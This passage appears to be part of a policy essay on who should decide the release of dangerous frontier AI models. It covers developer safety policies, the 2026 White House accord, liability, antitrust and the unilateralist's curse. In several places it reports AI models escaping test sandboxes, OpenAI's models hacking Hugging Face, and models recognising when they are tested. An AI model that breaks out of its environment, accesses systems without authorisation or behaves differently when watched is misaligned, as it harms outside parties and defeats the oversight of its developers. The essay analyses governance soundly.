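OpenAI can use its clause only if it confirms what the rival has done, announces the adjustment, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, but outsiders would at least know that it had used the clause.

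Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. The October 2024 version had kept a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version still allowed Anthropic to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means temporarily if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

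Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. A "highly capable" model is one that can automate AI research to the degree described in the policy's threshold, so neither promise applies to a model that is only very good at attacking software. Both promises also depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely check.

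Anthropic's revised policy drops the general obligation to stop developing a dangerous model but leaves the company free to do so, as the update of 2 April made explicit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* overstated the change by reporting that the company would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable or better model. Five days after that update, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

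Reactions to the rewrite differed mainly over how much the old promise had been worth. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but expresses concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and so made later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. Both views give an infrastructure operator reason not to plan around a threshold that the developer can revise before its next release.

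The new policy also includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Such goals can still prompt safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its filters by 6 October, almost three months early. These filters cover chemical and biological weapons, an area where the policy does have thresholds.

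### Pledges brokered by governments

A joint promise might reassure companies that each fear their rivals will go ahead. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House, which were public promises that no statute required. They agreed to test models internally and with outside experts before release and to protect unreleased weights, but did not promise to withhold a model that tested badly.

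Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in a pledge that the British and South Korean governments brokered. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Each company set its own thresholds, so how much the pledge restricted it depended on how strict those thresholds were.

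The latest pledge dates from 29 September 2026. Press reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each name is half of the document's title, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives in full. President Trump told federal agencies that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

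Six company leaders signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 pledge. All six companies are American, whereas the Seoul group included the Chinese developer Zhipu and the French developer Mistral.

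The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
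2. An internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the wording on unintended hacking follows the escapes from test environments that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed.

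None of the accord's four layers includes a capability threshold or requires a company to delay a release. A company could find that its model can attack power stations, report this to its board committee and release the model the next day without breaking the accord. The accord is weaker than the Seoul pledge on this point, though it provides for more checking. The 2023 companies agreed to outside testing of models, while the 2026 signatories agreed to outside checks, overseen by a board committee, on whether their own controls work.

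How useful those checks are depends on terms that the accord does not define. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that broadly welcomes the accord, asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust". For example, Anthropic tested its models for sandbox escapes by giving them more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the environment in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but an auditor could not tell from the accord whether 3.1% is good enough.

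The accord does not define independence either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor. Anthropic's policy is stricter about who reviews its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and they should not depend on AI developers for all their income. They also write a public report. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the findings to the government, its customers or the public.

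The Cato Institute also points out that the accord doesn't bind new developers that haven't signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in standards that courts may one day treat as normal practice for the whole industry. The government's role is unclear. Signatories don't know whether a favourable audit would protect them from legal action, or whether a bad one could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an export ban.

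### What could make a promise binding

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the administration announced no mechanism to enforce it. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A promise like this has legal force only if some other body of law makes it enforceable.

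A contract is the simplest way to create a duty, but a public pledge usually isn't a contract. American courts generally look for an exchange, and the public gives a developer nothing in return for its safety framework. A large customer could negotiate a specific term, such as 60 days' notice before the developer releases a model above an agreed level of cyber capability, and could claim damages if the developer broke it. A government buyer would have more leverage, because a contractor that knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss. But contracts mainly protect those who sign them. The maintainers of wolfSSL, for example, would have no claim under an agreement between Anthropic and a bank.

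Under securities law, investors who buy newly issued shares, such as those Anthropic sold in November, can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to argue later that the company hid the danger, but it would not excuse a false claim that a particular safeguard was in place.

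The SEC has tried to apply these rules to a company's published security practices. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks, partly over a security statement on the company's website. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed the claim about that statement to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. The ruling suggests that a detailed safety framework could support a fraud claim, but the SEC's withdrawal shows that enforcement depends on the agency's priorities. Any compensation would go to shareholders, not to a hospital that suffered an attack.

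The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, it must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It cannot normally fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken privacy promises to its users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of the resulting order.

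The Cato Institute suggests that publishing the accord's commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. The commitment to use an outside auditor would be the easiest to enforce, because it is simple to check whether a company has one. A commitment to "robust" controls would be much harder to litigate. A company that publicly amends its framework before acting on the change will also have a good defence, because its customers could read the new rule. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball considers the omission of the FTC notable.

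People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer without showing that the company broke a promise. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The claim relies partly on a California law against unauthorised computer access. Such a suit can compensate victims and make companies more careful, but it begins after the damage has occurred.

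### Antitrust limits on joint decisions

A joint decision to withhold models could work where one company's restraint would achieve little, because no participant could use the delay to overtake the others, but it also carries the greatest antitrust risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may generally decide by itself not to sell a product, as Anthropic did in April, and its competitors may independently decide to do the same. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back their models until a certain date, they would jointly limit what customers could buy. The government could sue them, and so could customers, who would recover three times their losses if they won.

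The agreement might violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they were setting a safety standard, not avoiding competition. That argument would be stronger for a shared test that any developer could pass than for a shared release date.

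Government encouragement offers companies limited protection from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' tacit approval did not make oil companies' joint scheme to raise prices lawful. Trump's signature on the accord is therefore unlikely to protect the six companies if they discuss release dates at their standards meetings. They run less risk when each responds separately to an official request, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did when the NSA asked them to pause cryptography research.

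Sharing technical information carries less antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption for them. The exemption did not cover boycotts or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", a phrase that could easily include an unreleased model's launch date. Standards carry a different risk because companies can use them to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A safety standard that only the six signatories of the accord could afford to meet would raise the same suspicion.

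Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections partly avoids the problem, because the company would respond to what it can observe, without needing an agreement with them. But it may know too little about their safeguards to act.

A 2026 bill would exempt cooperation on AI safety from antitrust law. The value of such an exemption depends on whether it covers joint delays or, like the 2015 law, only information sharing. If it covers only information sharing, companies could warn each other about a dangerous capability but would still risk a lawsuit by agreeing to hold it back. Exempting joint delays would remove that obstacle, but it would also let the leading developers decide together how long customers must wait, and they could use a safety delay to protect products they already sell. An outside authority could reduce that danger by approving each delay and setting its end date.

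## The case for leaving the decision to companies

Defenders of self-regulation rarely claim that AI companies should answer to nobody. The Cato Institute, for instance, supports outside audits and accepts that the FTC might punish broken promises. What they mostly oppose is a rule that makes a company wait for an official's permission before it releases a model. Their argument, put as strongly as possible, has four premises:

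1. Developers discover a dangerous capability before anyone else and understand it best.
2. They can act within days and revise their rules as models change, while legislation takes years.
3. Reputation, customers, recruitment, liability and investors all reward them for being careful.
4. Public control has serious costs of its own, including delay, burdens on small firms and political abuse.

Companies should therefore decide when to release their models, and to whom.

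### What developers know

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. During that time a bank or a water company could not have had a view on the model's release, because it did not know the model existed. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) accepts that developers are better placed to see a model's dangers early, though this is the only one of the paper's six criteria that favours them. Wang's main subject is who should approve the actions that AI systems take inside organisations, such as sending a file to an outside law firm. Wang would usually leave that to the organisation, which knows its own obligations and bears the consequences of a mistake. But when the question is whether to release a dangerous model at all, Wang calls strong developer authority "not only defensible but often necessary".

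This supports controlling a model early, before it spreads, but someone other than the developer could exercise that control. One of Wang's own examples, Amodei's June proposal for outside testing and a power to block releases, would give the government the final decision.

Knowing best is also different from having the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund called inferring the second from the first the "expert/boss fallacy" in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether better-informed citizens should have more votes. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund asked. He thought that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to reasonable people generally. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are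 more of us".

Caplan's reply has some force when the question is technical. On an influential view associated with the philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Most of us would do well to follow an engineer who closes a bridge. A developer may have that kind of authority on whether a model can build a working exploit, but it has no comparable expertise on how much risk a hospital's patients should bear so that programmers can have a better tool a month sooner. Developers have not even settled on a common way to answer such questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how they could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Two companies could get identical test results and make opposite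 decisions without either making a technical error.

Developers' technical knowledge has limits too. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed" (*Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic). It also warned that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results less reliable (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). OpenAI was not the first to understand what was happening when its models hacked Hugging Face. Its engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). Hugging Face had detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible.

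Defenders of company control can fairly answer that outsiders usually know even less than the developer. That is true early in a model's life, but developers can share much of what they know. Once Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview, it measured the model's attack skills itself. An outside decision-maker would depend on the developer for access and early warning, but could check the developer's conclusions.

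### Speed and flexibility

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company didn't need a hearing or a new law to do this. Legislation has been slower. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to a Senate committee in 2023, and by mid-October 2026 Congress had still not passed a federal AI law, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.

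Detailed rules also go out of date. If Congress had based a legal test on hacking puzzles like the ones Anthropic used in April, Mythos Preview would have made the test useless by solving all of them. A company can replace such a test in a week. The Cato Institute likes the White House accord partly for this reason. It thinks laws that try to prevent harm in advance are often too prescriptive, whereas the accord's auditors need no government licence. An audit could reveal a faulty process before anybody is hurt. If something still went wrong, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

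Voluntary measures can also start before everyone agrees on the details. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, including football referees and banking supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. So they ask AI companies to begin by publishing who can stop a decision and who answers for it, which one company could do alone within a week. They want contracts, an independent body and eventually laws to follow.

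Flexibility also lets a company loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them, which is why Mowshowitz concludes that in Anthropic's revised safety policy "the central principle is trust." Defenders can reply that a company risks its reputation each time it publishes a change, but this helps only if its reputation matters enough to affect its decisions.

The comparison between a company and a legislature is also slightly unfair, because Congress would not have to judge each model. It could pass one law creating an agency that can act in days and update its own tests, which would greatly reduce companies' advantage in speed. The argument from speed is therefore strongest now, while no such agency exists. Amodei himself uses the slowness of politics as an argument for legislation. In a June essay, he contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with policy that "moves very slowly" and called for mandatory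 testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also wrote in the essay that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough".

### Incentives and the "race to the top"

A company that can detect a danger and act on it quickly still needs a reason to do so. Amodei's explanation is a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

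Amodei describes how recruitment can spread responsible practices between AI companies. When Anthropic becomes known for such a practice, some candidates choose it for that reason, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Amodei thinks all this works best when the careful company is also the leading one, though he admits that staying in the lead speeds up everybody else. He also calls the opposite pressure, a commercial race to the bottom, "very real".

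Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent example. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). The theory predicts this kind of copying, but OpenAI had its own reason to welcome evaluators after the Hugging Face break-in.

Evaluators also cost little compared with a delay. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Limits on the pace of development would cost far more. In September, Amodei did not promise to adopt them alone and wrote that they would require coordination across the industry, some of it with government support. Anthropic went further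 in November, when it delayed training for six weeks. The delay is better evidence that the company is willing to bear a cost, though it does not yet show that rivals will follow.

Amodei has argued that Anthropic often makes such sacrifices. In October he listed nine decisions of this kind, including holding back its Mythos-class models from February to June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his post: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine items that suggested the opposite. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin's list included about $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called some of these ordinary business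 and conceded that the company could have handled others better. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's sacrifices were large but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

The comment about second place poses a problem for the theory. If a careful company has to be in the lead to get the others to improve their safety practices, then any caution that makes it lose the lead also weakens its influence on safety. Even a sincere company would therefore have a safety argument for releasing its next model on time.

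Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Wang and Soni report that its revenue depends on new models and that it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Customers do not always prefer the more careful product. According to Amodei, rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason to buy from them instead.

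A delay is especially expensive for a company with large fixed costs. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud-computing contracts over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them, according to figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash. If a delay reduces usage, income falls but the bills stay the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and sees this as a reason for regulation, which can change what the market rewards.

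It is unclear whether investors reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the shares joined a major MSCI stock index at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy them, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, concludes that outsiders cannot tell what caused the rise. Before Anthropic went public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests.

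Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they have some freedom to make cautious decisions that other shareholders dislike. But this means Anthropic's caution depends heavily on what a few people believe, and the founders' control offers no assurance that companies with different owners will be cautious.

Liability gives every developer some reason to be careful, up to a limit. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over computers across the internet. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised another $81 billion in November. A catastrophe could ruin the company and wipe out its shareholders. That is a powerful deterrent, but it is no stronger when the damage is ten times what the company can pay than when it is twice. Insurance may not cover the rest.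 Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an event, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Reputation has a similar weakness. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic expects a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and its own business. That gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But a careful company would share the blame for a careless one's accident, so it doesn't get the full benefit of its own good conduct.

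I would not call the incentives for caution imaginary.

### The costs of public control

An official review can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the earlier example, repair takes 120 days and defenders have a model 90 days before attackers get a comparable one elsewhere. If officials spend 60 days reviewing the model before any outsider may use it, the head start shrinks to 30 days and exposure rises from 30 days to 90. A review that let vetted defenders begin at once would avoid the added exposure, so the harm depends largely on how the rules treat restricted access.

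In August David Sacks attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He said the "self" in self-regulation was a fig leaf because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He added that drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products and that China would win if AI companies had to wait that long. Years of review would be ruinous in a field where a model is out of date within months. But a review could be limited to a few weeks and to models with new capabilities, so most releases would not have to wait.

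The James Madison Institute, a free-market research organisation in Florida, worries more about how officials would use power over releases. The institute's *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions. It might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, which began in 2022 by requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, later added security assessments for generative AI, and came to withhold approval until a model also satisfied officials ideologically.

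China was already censoring the internet when it introduced these rules, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where courts protect free speech. But the point about leverage doesn't depend on China. An official who can delay a product worth billions can ask for favours in private, and the company may agree rather than sue.

Loesel would rely instead on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Companies could give it any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release so the government could identify threats and prepare a response. This would need no new law. It would inform officials without giving them the power to demand concessions, but a company could also ignore their findings.

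The Cato Institute has a related fear that, because the accord does not address the government's role, the executive could punish companies with little justification, for instance through export controls like those used against Anthropic in June. It considers this "ripe for abuse" and contrary to the rule of law. This is a convincing objection to arbitrary power, but the executive has that power even without a licensing statute. A law that specified exactly when officials may act, and let a court overrule them, might reduce the danger.

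Even people who favour regulation take seriously the risk that it will be abused. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to use against a company they dislike.

Regulation may also protect large companies from small ones. The American Conservative argues that only established, wealthy firms could meet heavy requirements, and that Anthropic's proposals would produce a cartel. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by exempting smaller firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, however, startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the extra burden. A large customer might still demand similar paperwork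 from a small firm. The burden is less of an obstacle to developers training a frontier model from scratch, because they already need enormous sums for computing.

Sacks has gone further and accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thinks the company's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. Sincere people can still propose rules that suit them, so the rules need scrutiny whatever the motive, as do voluntary standards such as the accord's.

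### How far the argument reaches

If the premises hold, developers need a large role in release decisions. They have to look for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards, warn others early and stop a release at once when something looks wrong. No public body could do all this for them, and they should not have to wait for permission to stop a release.

A developer's knowledge and speed are good reasons to let it withhold a model immediately. They are weaker reasons to give it the final say over a release, because an outside body with access to the same evidence could check that decision first. A developer can later reverse a decision to withhold a model, although in the meantime its customers lose a product and some defenders may lose a useful tool. If it releases a model that can attack shared software, people who had no part in the decision may suffer harm that nobody can undo.

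Defenders of giving companies the final say need to show that an outside check would do more harm than it prevents. Loesel and the Cato Institute give good reasons to fear a check with vague limits or room for political favours, but these reasons do not rule out a narrow one. Much then depends on how often a developer that stands to gain from a release would wrongly approve it.

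## The case against relying on companies

Two American publications praised Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview but still found the episode alarming. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in April 2026 by Just Security, a website about law and national security, argues that people had reason to feel relieved but not protected, because no regulator could have made Anthropic hold the model back. *After Mythos*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, adds that little would compel the next developer with such a model to show the same restraint. Both conclude that a developer should not decide alone whether a dangerous model reaches the public.

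The two publications make four claims against relying on companies. First, companies bear little of the harm that a release may cause. Second, one permissive company can undo the caution of all the others. Third, a company can rewrite its own rules, and outsiders cannot check whether it followed them. Fourth, the people at risk deserve a say even when the company chooses well. Neither publication works through the economics or the philosophy behind these claims, but other writers have. The claims are independent, and each calls for a different remedy.

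### Most of the harm falls on outsiders

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage to hospitals, banks and utilities. The expected loss is the probability times the damage, or $2 billion. If courts would make the developer pay 5% of the damage, its expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. A developer that expects to earn $500 million from the release would therefore gain $400 million on average, while everyone else faces an expected loss of $1.9 billion. Economists call such a cost, which falls on people outside a transaction, an externality.

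The figures are illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect the developer's share to be small. Victims may be unable to prove which model the attackers used, a court may hold only the attackers responsible, and many people will lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Bankruptcy is a less important reason. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that private insurers will cover for one company, while several startups probably could not. Anthropic was a doubtful case in mid-2025 but has since raised enough money to pay $5 billion many times over.

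Victims could not rely on insurance for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers can absorb catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and gives the collapse of critical infrastructure as an example of a larger loss. Victims or taxpayers would bear most of the $100 billion.

A developer can also try to reduce its share through legislation. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would have excused developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under that rule, a merely negligent developer in the example would count none of the $2 billion. The statehouse reporter Camryn Cutinello described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely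 to pass. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that by mid-May OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision and joined Anthropic in backing a much stronger bill. A week later, the Senate sent the original bill back to committee.

Critics of regulation can object that developers do not receive all the benefits of a release either. A programmer may pay $20 a month for a model that saves her a week of work, and patients may benefit from a drug that researchers found using the model. A developer that ignores those benefits may be too cautious about releasing models.

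A little algebra shows when. Let B be the total benefit of a release and c the share of it that the company captures. Let L be the expected harm and s the share of it that the company pays. The release is good for society if B > L, but it is good for the company if cB > sL, which is the same as

B > (s / c) × L

A company makes the right choice if its share of the benefits equals its share of the harm. In the example, the expected harm (L) is $2 billion and the company bears 5% of it (s). A company that captures 20% of the benefits will release the model once total benefits exceed $500 million, a quarter of the expected harm. A company that captures only 2% will wait until they exceed $5 billion, and so will withhold some models that would do more good than harm.

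The lower figure is plausible. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. If developers captured a similarly small share of the value of their releases, they would be too careful, and the first claim against them would fail.

Nordhaus's estimate probably doesn't hold when companies are racing. He measured what innovators kept after competitors had caught up, whereas a release decision is often about whether to launch this month or in three months. An early launch can win customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival. If it brings a company $300 million, of which $250 million comes at rivals' expense, the company may gain more than society does. In that case c, the company's gain as a percentage of society's, is above 100%, and the company is much too eager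 to launch.

Trout also expects the race to distort safety work. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so companies compete to fix that, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few sales. He points to press reports of rushed safety tests and to a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence is suggestive at best, since researchers may want more of their own kind of work. Rivals can also copy safety findings, so a company that pays for the research captures little of its value and has less reason to fund it, which makes companies less safe.

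If the only problem were that other people bear the costs of a company's accidents, lawmakers could shift more of those costs to the company through stricter liability and still let it make each release decision. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, because an insurer would demand precautions before anything went wrong. But he doubts that money alone explains how these companies behave. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much as they do now.

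### One permissive developer is enough

A developer that cared about everybody's losses as much as its own could still misjudge a release, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem, which arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone and each acts on their own judgement. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but their restraint made no difference once he had acted.

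Suppose that n developers are each considering whether to release a model that would do more harm than good, and that each mistakenly releases it with probability p. If their decisions are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Even if each of the ten cut its chance of error to 5%, the chance that at least one errs would still be 40%. As more companies reach the frontier, each has to become more careful to keep the overall risk from rising.

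The overall risk depends most on the least careful company. If one developer has a 30% chance of wrongly releasing a model and four others have a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one releases it is 43%. If those four never made mistakes, the chance would still be 30%. This limits what Amodei's "race to the top" can achieve, because the companies that copy good practices are probably not the ones that most need them. Trout suspects that the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is also the one that most underestimates the danger.

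Real developers are not independent, since they hire from the same small pool of people and often use the same tests. If all five always reached the same decision, the risk in the first example would fall from 41% to 10%, the chance that a single developer errs. Real cases lie between these two figures. Developers can agree because they have copied one another or because they have learned from one another, and the effects are very different.

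In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller model, each developer's estimate of a release's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the release would be harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One developer acting alone would wrongly judge the release worthwhile about 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance of a release depends on how they decide.

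| How five developers decide | Chance of the harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own evidence | 58% |
| All rely on the same test result | 16% |
| They hold a majority vote and obey it | 3% |
| They pool their separate evidence and act on the average | 1% |

When all five rely on one test, the risk falls because there is only one chance to be wrong, but nobody's judgement has improved, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion. A reader commenting on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this point with a population that takes all its views on a subject from one guru. Pooling separate evidence works much better because the errors partly cancel out. With five separate estimates, the average here has less than half the typical error of one.

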